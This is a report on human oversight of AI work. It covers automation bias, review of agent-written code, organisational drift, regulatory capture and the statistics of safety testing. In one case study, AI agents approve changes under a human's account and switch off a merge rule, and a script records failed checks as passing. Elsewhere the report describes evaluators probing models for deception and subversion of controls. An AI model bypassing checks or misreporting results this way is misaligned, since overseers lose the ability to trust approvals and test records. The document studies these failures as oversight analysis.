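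Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The suggestions were simulated, so rates in hospitals may differ, but the experiment shows that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, the strength of the bias also appears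 to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the outcome.

People do not always favour AI-written work, however. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real software vulnerabilities. AI models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human fix, though most paid no attention to the label. This is evidence against a general tendency to trust AI too much, but it does not show that people review AI's work better, since a person who rejects a fix because of its label has not found anything wrong with it.

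*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It reports that 71 per cent of agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) received a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for human-written ones in the same projects. But AI agents alone carried out 58 per cent of those reviews, and humans alone carried out 8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for human-written pull requests. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent. Reviewing AI-generated code may also take people more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

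It is less clear whether human review is declining. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

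Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only person to examine 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests, while the corresponding figure for human-written ones was 22 per cent. These figures come from public projects, so they are weak evidence about AI companies' private code.

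Reviewers' work could also get harder without any growth in its volume, if newer models make mistakes that are more difficult to spot.

### When an approval does not show who decided

Most companies would judge their coverage from records, which can mislead. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined 12 weeks of development at Bashi AI, the London start-up where Manji is technical lead. The company has three engineers and makes credit-analysis software. It required every change to pass a test and be approved by someone other than its author before entering the main code. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 changes, excluding routine updates by an automatic tool, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27 per cent), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account.

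Manji had intended the process to work this way. An agent examined a colleague's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Manji made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which. An auditor would have seen 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In the preceding days, agents had also switched off the rule's enforcement for individual merges, and a script had recorded failed checks as passing.

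Bashi AI's case shows that a company can meet a two-person rule every time without knowing whether a second person looked. One start-up's account of itself cannot show how common this is, and the company was tightening its rules over the period, so its controls were not simply weakening. Manji was directing many agents at once, a position that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies as a general problem. Users have to pursue their own goal with an agent while authorising its steps, checking its accuracy and anticipating harm. Developers mostly judge agents by results such as speed and accuracy, and pay less attention to what the person in charge needs in order to oversee them.

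### The Challenger launch and the normalisation of deviance

Someone who skips a check for the first time usually knows they are skipping it. After a hundred repetitions without a problem, the team may come to see the shorter procedure as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986.

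The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for gas damaging the rings, but this happened on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and concluded that the ring had a sufficient safety margin, with a second ring behind it, and that the damage was an acceptable risk. Later flights brought more damage, and Vaughan found that the two organisations responded in the same sequence each time. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, which came to include their earlier decisions to accept the risk, then officially accepted it again and launched.

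On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the following morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold would stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. The discussion that evening had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included earlier flights without damage. It found damage on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

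Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was safe, although she had expected to find that they broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Three conditions help to explain why they were so wrong.

Production pressure is the incentive to reduce the delay and expense of safety work. NASA had promised a busy flight programme and had already postponed this launch several times. Engineers were supposed to show that a launch was safe, but that evening those who objected had to prove it was unsafe, and they did not have enough data to do so.

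False assurance from past success is the habit of treating each uneventful outcome as strong evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk of disaster had been one in 25 per flight, NASA would still have had a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). The record was therefore some evidence that the shuttle was not extremely dangerous, but NASA could not use it to tell a safe vehicle from one that would fail every few years. It was even weaker evidence about the safety of a launch in colder weather than any before it.

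Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of work keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody tries to hide anything. Specialists summarise their findings for managers, who summarise them again, and doubts get left out. The NASA officials who gave the final approval for Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch.

### Rasmussen and Dekker on drift

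Vaughan's study explains how experts came to accept a growing risk. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen asked why organisations tend to move towards danger. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described an organisation as operating within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts it, crossing the second gives its staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third causes accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and employees look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both adjustments tend to push the organisation towards the accident boundary. Losses appear in the accounts and employees feel overwork directly, but people may not know where the accident boundary lies until they cross it.

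The company in the review example would be under both pressures. Its managers want the new code, and its engineers cannot read 1,600 changes a day. Shorter reviews relieve both pressures, and the drawback does not become visible until an unread change does damage.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) emphasises how small the steps towards failure can be. One of its cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 with 88 people on board after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out for lack of grease. In the 1960s, guidance for the original version of the aircraft called for lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline had extended the interval to about 2,550 hours in several steps. Each step seemed modest compared with the interval already in use, though a single increase from 350 hours to 2,550 would probably have caused alarm.

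### Do AI developers fit the pattern?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most advanced AI have the same organisational weaknesses as NASA before Challenger, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its 1979 accident, and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They add a fourth mechanism, the loss of independent oversight, to production pressure, false assurance and structural secrecy, and consider it the most advanced of the four in AI.

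In their account, production pressure comes from competition between a handful of developers and from rivalry between the United States and China. Tests that could delay a release become obstacles, and staff who urge caution have to make the case against those who want to proceed. False assurance comes from good test results and uneventful releases, which companies treat as confirming that both the model and the tests are sound. Each such release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model, even though it is more capable. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives. A safety team may document a serious finding that never affects the decision to release.

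The evidence about NASA and Boeing is stronger than the evidence about AI companies. Investigators had documents and testimony from inside both organisations. For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on published arguments and on public statements by safety researchers who resigned, such as Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. These first-hand statements deserve weight, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. The claim about the burden of proof has even weaker support, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, neither of which could be based on observing how today's developers decide on a release.

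Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". The resignations and the frequent changes to companies' safety policies would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose comparing dates to see whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or a competitor's move, which would suggest normalisation. Nobody has yet published results from such a test, and it might not be decisive, because in a fast-moving industry a new finding and a rival's release can easily fall in the same month.

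The idea of normalised deviance is also hard to apply to AI developers, because it requires a norm from which to deviate, and they often have no settled standard for how much testing is enough. NASA had a norm, since the design did not permit hot gas to damage the rings. Barkett and colleagues reply that the lack of a standard makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but the check in such a company was weak from the start. Drift better describes a company that once had a definite practice, such as human review of every change, and later relaxed it.

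The review experiments provide some direct evidence of false assurance, though in individuals rather than organisations. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that they met immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. A single success seemed to be enough for their attention to lapse. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. One person they interviewed described the same change at work: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found a fall in unreviewed pull requests, which would mean that many programmers became more careful with AI code as they gained experience of it.

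### Disasters, hindsight and organisations that resist drift

Researchers who study drift usually start from a disaster, which makes drift look more dangerous than it may be. Suppose that 80 out of 100 companies have let their checks slip, and two of those 80 suffer a disaster. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find drift in both cases and may conclude that it leads to catastrophe, even though the other 78 companies drifted without one. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the mechanisms work and not how often they end in failure. They cite a 2023 review in which Sedlar and colleagues examined 33 studies and found normalisation of deviance in all five industries covered, from rail to healthcare. This supports the claim that the process is widespread, but it also makes the process a poor predictor of accidents, because most organisations in those industries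 do not have a disaster in any given year.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgement too. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some groups how it ended, giving each a different ending. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who had heard none did, and the ending also changed which details they thought mattered. Someone who reads NASA's files after 1986 will notice every mention of an O-ring, whereas the engineers saw those warnings among many other technical problems. Vaughan tried to avoid this by reconstructing what people knew at each stage, and found that the warnings had seemed mixed, weak or routine at the time. Researchers have had no comparable access to AI companies' files, so outsiders who describe drift there have much less evidence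 to work from.

Some organisations seem to do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, later described the habits these organisations share. Staff treat small faults as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide in an emergency, regardless of rank. On the carrier Carl Vinson, for example, a seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they publicly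 commended the seaman.

These organisations suggest that competent people under pressure do not inevitably drift. But researchers chose to study them for their good records, just as others chose NASA for its disaster, and luck may partly explain a good record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous incidents in the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

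AI developers would also find some of the conditions hard to copy. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with aircraft that stay in service for decades, and the navy can halt flying for an afternoon without losing customers. An AI company's staff may have only a few months to learn how a model fails before they have to start on its successor.

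## What happens when overseers depend on the companies they oversee?

Outside overseers are supposed to notice when an organisation's own checks have weakened, because they do not share its deadlines or habits. They need to know enough about the organisation to do this, and their main source of information is often the organisation itself.

Overseers tend to become dependent on companies gradually. The people who design a complicated system learn much about it that is never published, and the company keeps the records of its tests and faults. According to Barkett and colleagues, expertise in frontier AI comes from building it, so each year of progress widens the gap between what developers and others can assess. An overseer that lacks staff and data either delegates some of its work to the company or examines what the company agrees to show it. If this goes well for several years, repeating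 the company's checks starts to look like a waste of money. The overseer then does less of its own testing, its specialists lose practice or leave for the industry, and it has to rely on the company even more.

Regulatory capture goes further than dependence, because regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to their own advantage, for instance to keep out competitors. The legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for a form that needs no bribes or promises of jobs, in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they respect its experts and move in the same circles. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), warn that people diagnose capture too readily. They ask for evidence that policy moved away from the public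 interest and that the industry's own efforts caused the change.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

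Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The company was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

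The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and it has long appointed manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. At first it chose these people itself and they reported to it. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the company selected and managed them. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in the unit that acted for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

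MCAS changed over the same period. It originally worked only in sharp turns at high speed, when two different kinds of sensor agreed, and it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor and could repeatedly move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing judged each change acceptable, much as Alaska Airlines had judged each longer interval between lubrications.

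The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the expansion. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Also in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency, although a jury acquitted the only one charged.

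The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes other information that stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees represented the FAA, doing the regulator's work while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. Some of them raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but these concerns did not reach the FAA.

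Missing information explains only part of what went wrong. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, including on how to protect the rudder cables from engine debris. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the managers' decisions to side with Boeing are better evidence of capture than the missing documents, because the agency's own experts had identified a problem.

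Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed the conditions. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at makers of large aircraft, and those employees can talk to FAA engineers directly. Managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose details of any system that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate its review of a critical new feature until it has examined the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

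The results so far are mixed. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation harder, but still possible. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA's administrator, Mike Whitaker, later told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had concentrated on auditing paperwork. The blowout was a manufacturing failure, and the 2020 law dealt mainly with design, so it is only indirect evidence about the reforms. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019.

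### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

No regulator in the United States was certifying AI, so AI companies had no such work to take over. Outside evaluators need the companies' permission to examine their systems. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

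The most detailed outside study so far is by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks.

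Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but were very unsure.

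Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR told them that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The evaluators disclose that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were free to share their highest-level conclusions and to list the important evidence they could not discuss. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

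*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which anyone would need to predict whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from a description of what limits the company's research. But the same analysis would help a regulator judge how quickly the danger might grow.

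METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa recounts, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was true of the central estimate but understated the acceleration, because it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

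The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than the progress it had observed. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

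METR had criticised the company before. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report in response. In these reviews, METR tested the company's claims instead of simply repeating them. It found these faults without building a frontier model, which suggests that Barkett and colleagues go too far when they write that expertise accumulates only where development happens.

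### The terms for embedded evaluators

METR's autumn assessment overlapped with a broader change in the access AI companies offer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

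| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | A scope that OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Fixed pilots: four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
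| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories that Anthropic set in advance | Confidential information |
| Ending | Access rests on a voluntary commitment | Pilots expire, and OpenAI would have to agree to an extension |

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. These categories are narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that applied to the November assessment, perhaps because that assessment began two months before the announcement. Future reports will show whether the narrower categories leave readers with more evidence. METR may comment publicly on the redactions,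 including whether it considers them justified. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors, given that nobody forced OpenAI to admit any, but also concludes that the access is much more restrictive than promised. Limited access can still suit a precise question. Transluce plans to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), which may not require all of the company's files.

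Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a wider task. Six Apollo staff will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own training or controls, whether this happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which proved useful within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If Apollo had not been free to discuss such limits, the public could have taken an inconclusive result as reassuring.

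Neither company's evaluators have a legal right to stay. Before Anthropic published its October terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The terms restrict what Anthropic can remove from a report, but they do not resolve that objection. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. Refusing payment does not rule out Kwak's cultural capture, which would operate through friendships and shared assumptions.

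Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave or choose which records they see. METR does publish findings, whereas US bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential. Legal authority has not always kept bank examiners independent. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim found that supervisory staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture "set in" within three weeks.

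### The case for dependence

Overseers that don't depend on companies may lack the information they need. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not accelerated. Scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, and no outsider could have obtained them without the company's help. If METR had refused any agreement that allowed redactions, the public would probably have lost METR's conclusions as well as the redacted evidence.

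Delegation also has a good record in aviation. Between early 2009 and January 2025, US airlines flew many millions of passenger jet flights without an accident that killed more than one person. This is far better evidence than the shuttle's 24 successful launches, although it leaves out the two MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. In 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Many of the checks Boeing's employees did were routine, and having a government engineer repeat them might have added little.

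The aviation record does not transfer easily to AI. Aircraft certification drew on decades of accident reports and detailed standards, and delegation on the MAX failed most seriously where Boeing had introduced something new. Frontier AI companies release models that are new in this way every few months. Anthropic also gave METR access by choice. A company with more to hide could refuse, so voluntary access would reveal most about the companies that need the least oversight.

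### What separates useful access from captured oversight

Overseers differ in who chooses what they examine. The FAA's certification engineers judged MCAS from documents Boeing sent them, which did not describe the expanded version. METR was better placed because it could request material that Anthropic had not offered, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. If evaluators published a list of refusals, readers could see where a company had influenced an investigation.

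An overseer also needs some evidence of its own. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models during its autumn assessment, so it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies also redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Combining the two approaches would let evaluators test a company's figures as well as read them.

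Redactions do less damage if someone outside the company can read the redacted material. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. A second evaluator or a regulator, bound by confidentiality, could also review the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions, without revealing it to competitors.

Evaluators' careers and finances also matter. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods. Such rules address the kind of conflict faced by Boeing's authorised employees, who could not easily criticise the MAX without risking their prospects at work. Barkett and colleagues would go further and fund evaluators from sources other than the companies. They would also give evaluators access that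 does not depend on a developer's cooperation, like the access accident investigators have in aviation.

Even an independent and well-informed overseer achieves little if nobody has to act on its findings. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot delay a model or require Anthropic to respond. The FAA had such power over the MAX, and by December 2018 it also had its own estimate of further crashes. Yet it did not ground the aircraft until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after regulators in China and Europe had done so.

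## Why do weaknesses stay hidden until stress or an incident?

Airlines flew the 737 MAX for 17 months before the first crash. Throughout that time, MCAS relied on a single sensor at low speeds, but this harmed no passengers. Such a fault is a latent weakness, which does no visible damage until it combines with other conditions, in this case a faulty sensor.

Hidden weaknesses can last for years. People treat a period without incidents as stronger evidence of safety than it is, and a single fault can disable several safeguards that look independent. Someone may notice the problem but be unable to fix it, or the harm may fall on people the responsible officials rarely hear from.

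### What an uneventful record can prove

Suppose a company tests an AI system 300 times without a failure. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 tests only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. But a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 tests 74 per cent of the time.

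The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. The space shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 12 per cent per flight.

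A low failure rate can still produce many failures when a model is used often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses.

| Uneventful trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
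| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These rates are upper limits, and the real rates may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit in later decisions, in order to be cautious, may lead to worse ones. It recommends using everything else known about the risk as well as the limit.

Safety tests that find no failures are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the results favour a failure rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 14 to one, but favour 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by only 1.3 to one. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless. But the most damaging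 failures, such as help with a biological weapon, may be among the rare ones, and Kaur notes that their true rates are disputed and largely unmeasured.

The rule of three also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*. AI tests are often not independent, because their writers produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. If each template yields ten prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur describes makes 300 tests equivalent to about 158 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1 per cent to roughly 1.9 per cent.

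The second condition fails whenever the developer updates the model, connects it to a new tool or sells it to a new kind of customer. The count then has to start again, because 300 clean tests of the old system put no firm limit on the failure rate of the new one. A mismatch between the tests and real use causes the same problem. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary users, so the test prompts may still resemble what people ask when they are trying to do harm.

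### Safeguards that share a fault

The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes in the slices open and close, and harm occurs when they line up. Reason distinguished active failures, such as a nurse's or pilot's mistake, from latent failures (or latent conditions). *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* traces latent failures to administrators, regulators and governments, whose decisions can weaken an organisation's defences long before someone's mistake exposes the weakness.

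Suppose an AI system has four safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous outputs. If the misses are independent, all four will miss the same output in 0.1⁴ of cases, or one in 10,000. Now suppose a common cause, such as a type of request that all four misclassify, disables them together 1 per cent of the time. They will then all fail in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 of cases, or about one in 100, which is roughly 100 times as often.

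If the company tests each safeguard separately, it will hardly notice the change, because each one's failure rate rises only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of tests. Testing all four on the same dangerous outputs would reveal the problem much sooner.

A combined test can miss a broken safeguard, though. If one of the four stops working entirely, the other three will still catch all but one in 1,000 dangerous outputs, so staff may see no harm for a long time. They need to test each safeguard alone to find a broken one, and all of them together to find a shared fault.

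*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. One is a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Techniques that work on every existing model might all stop working on the next, so their past success would give little warning. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often this would happen.

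Experiments with software give firmer evidence of shared faults. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that they generated 48 versions with 23 models and again found substantial common failure. Combining several versions still gave more reliable results on average than using one, even though the versions were not independent.

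Copies of a single model add much less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a forecasting market of ten copies of the same model. The market got 67.6 per cent of questions right, while a single copy got 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The copies' errors had an average correlation of about 0.68. With the same correction as for reworded prompts, ten copies are worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A company that used ten copies of a model to review each code change might think it had ten independent reviewers when it had little more than one.

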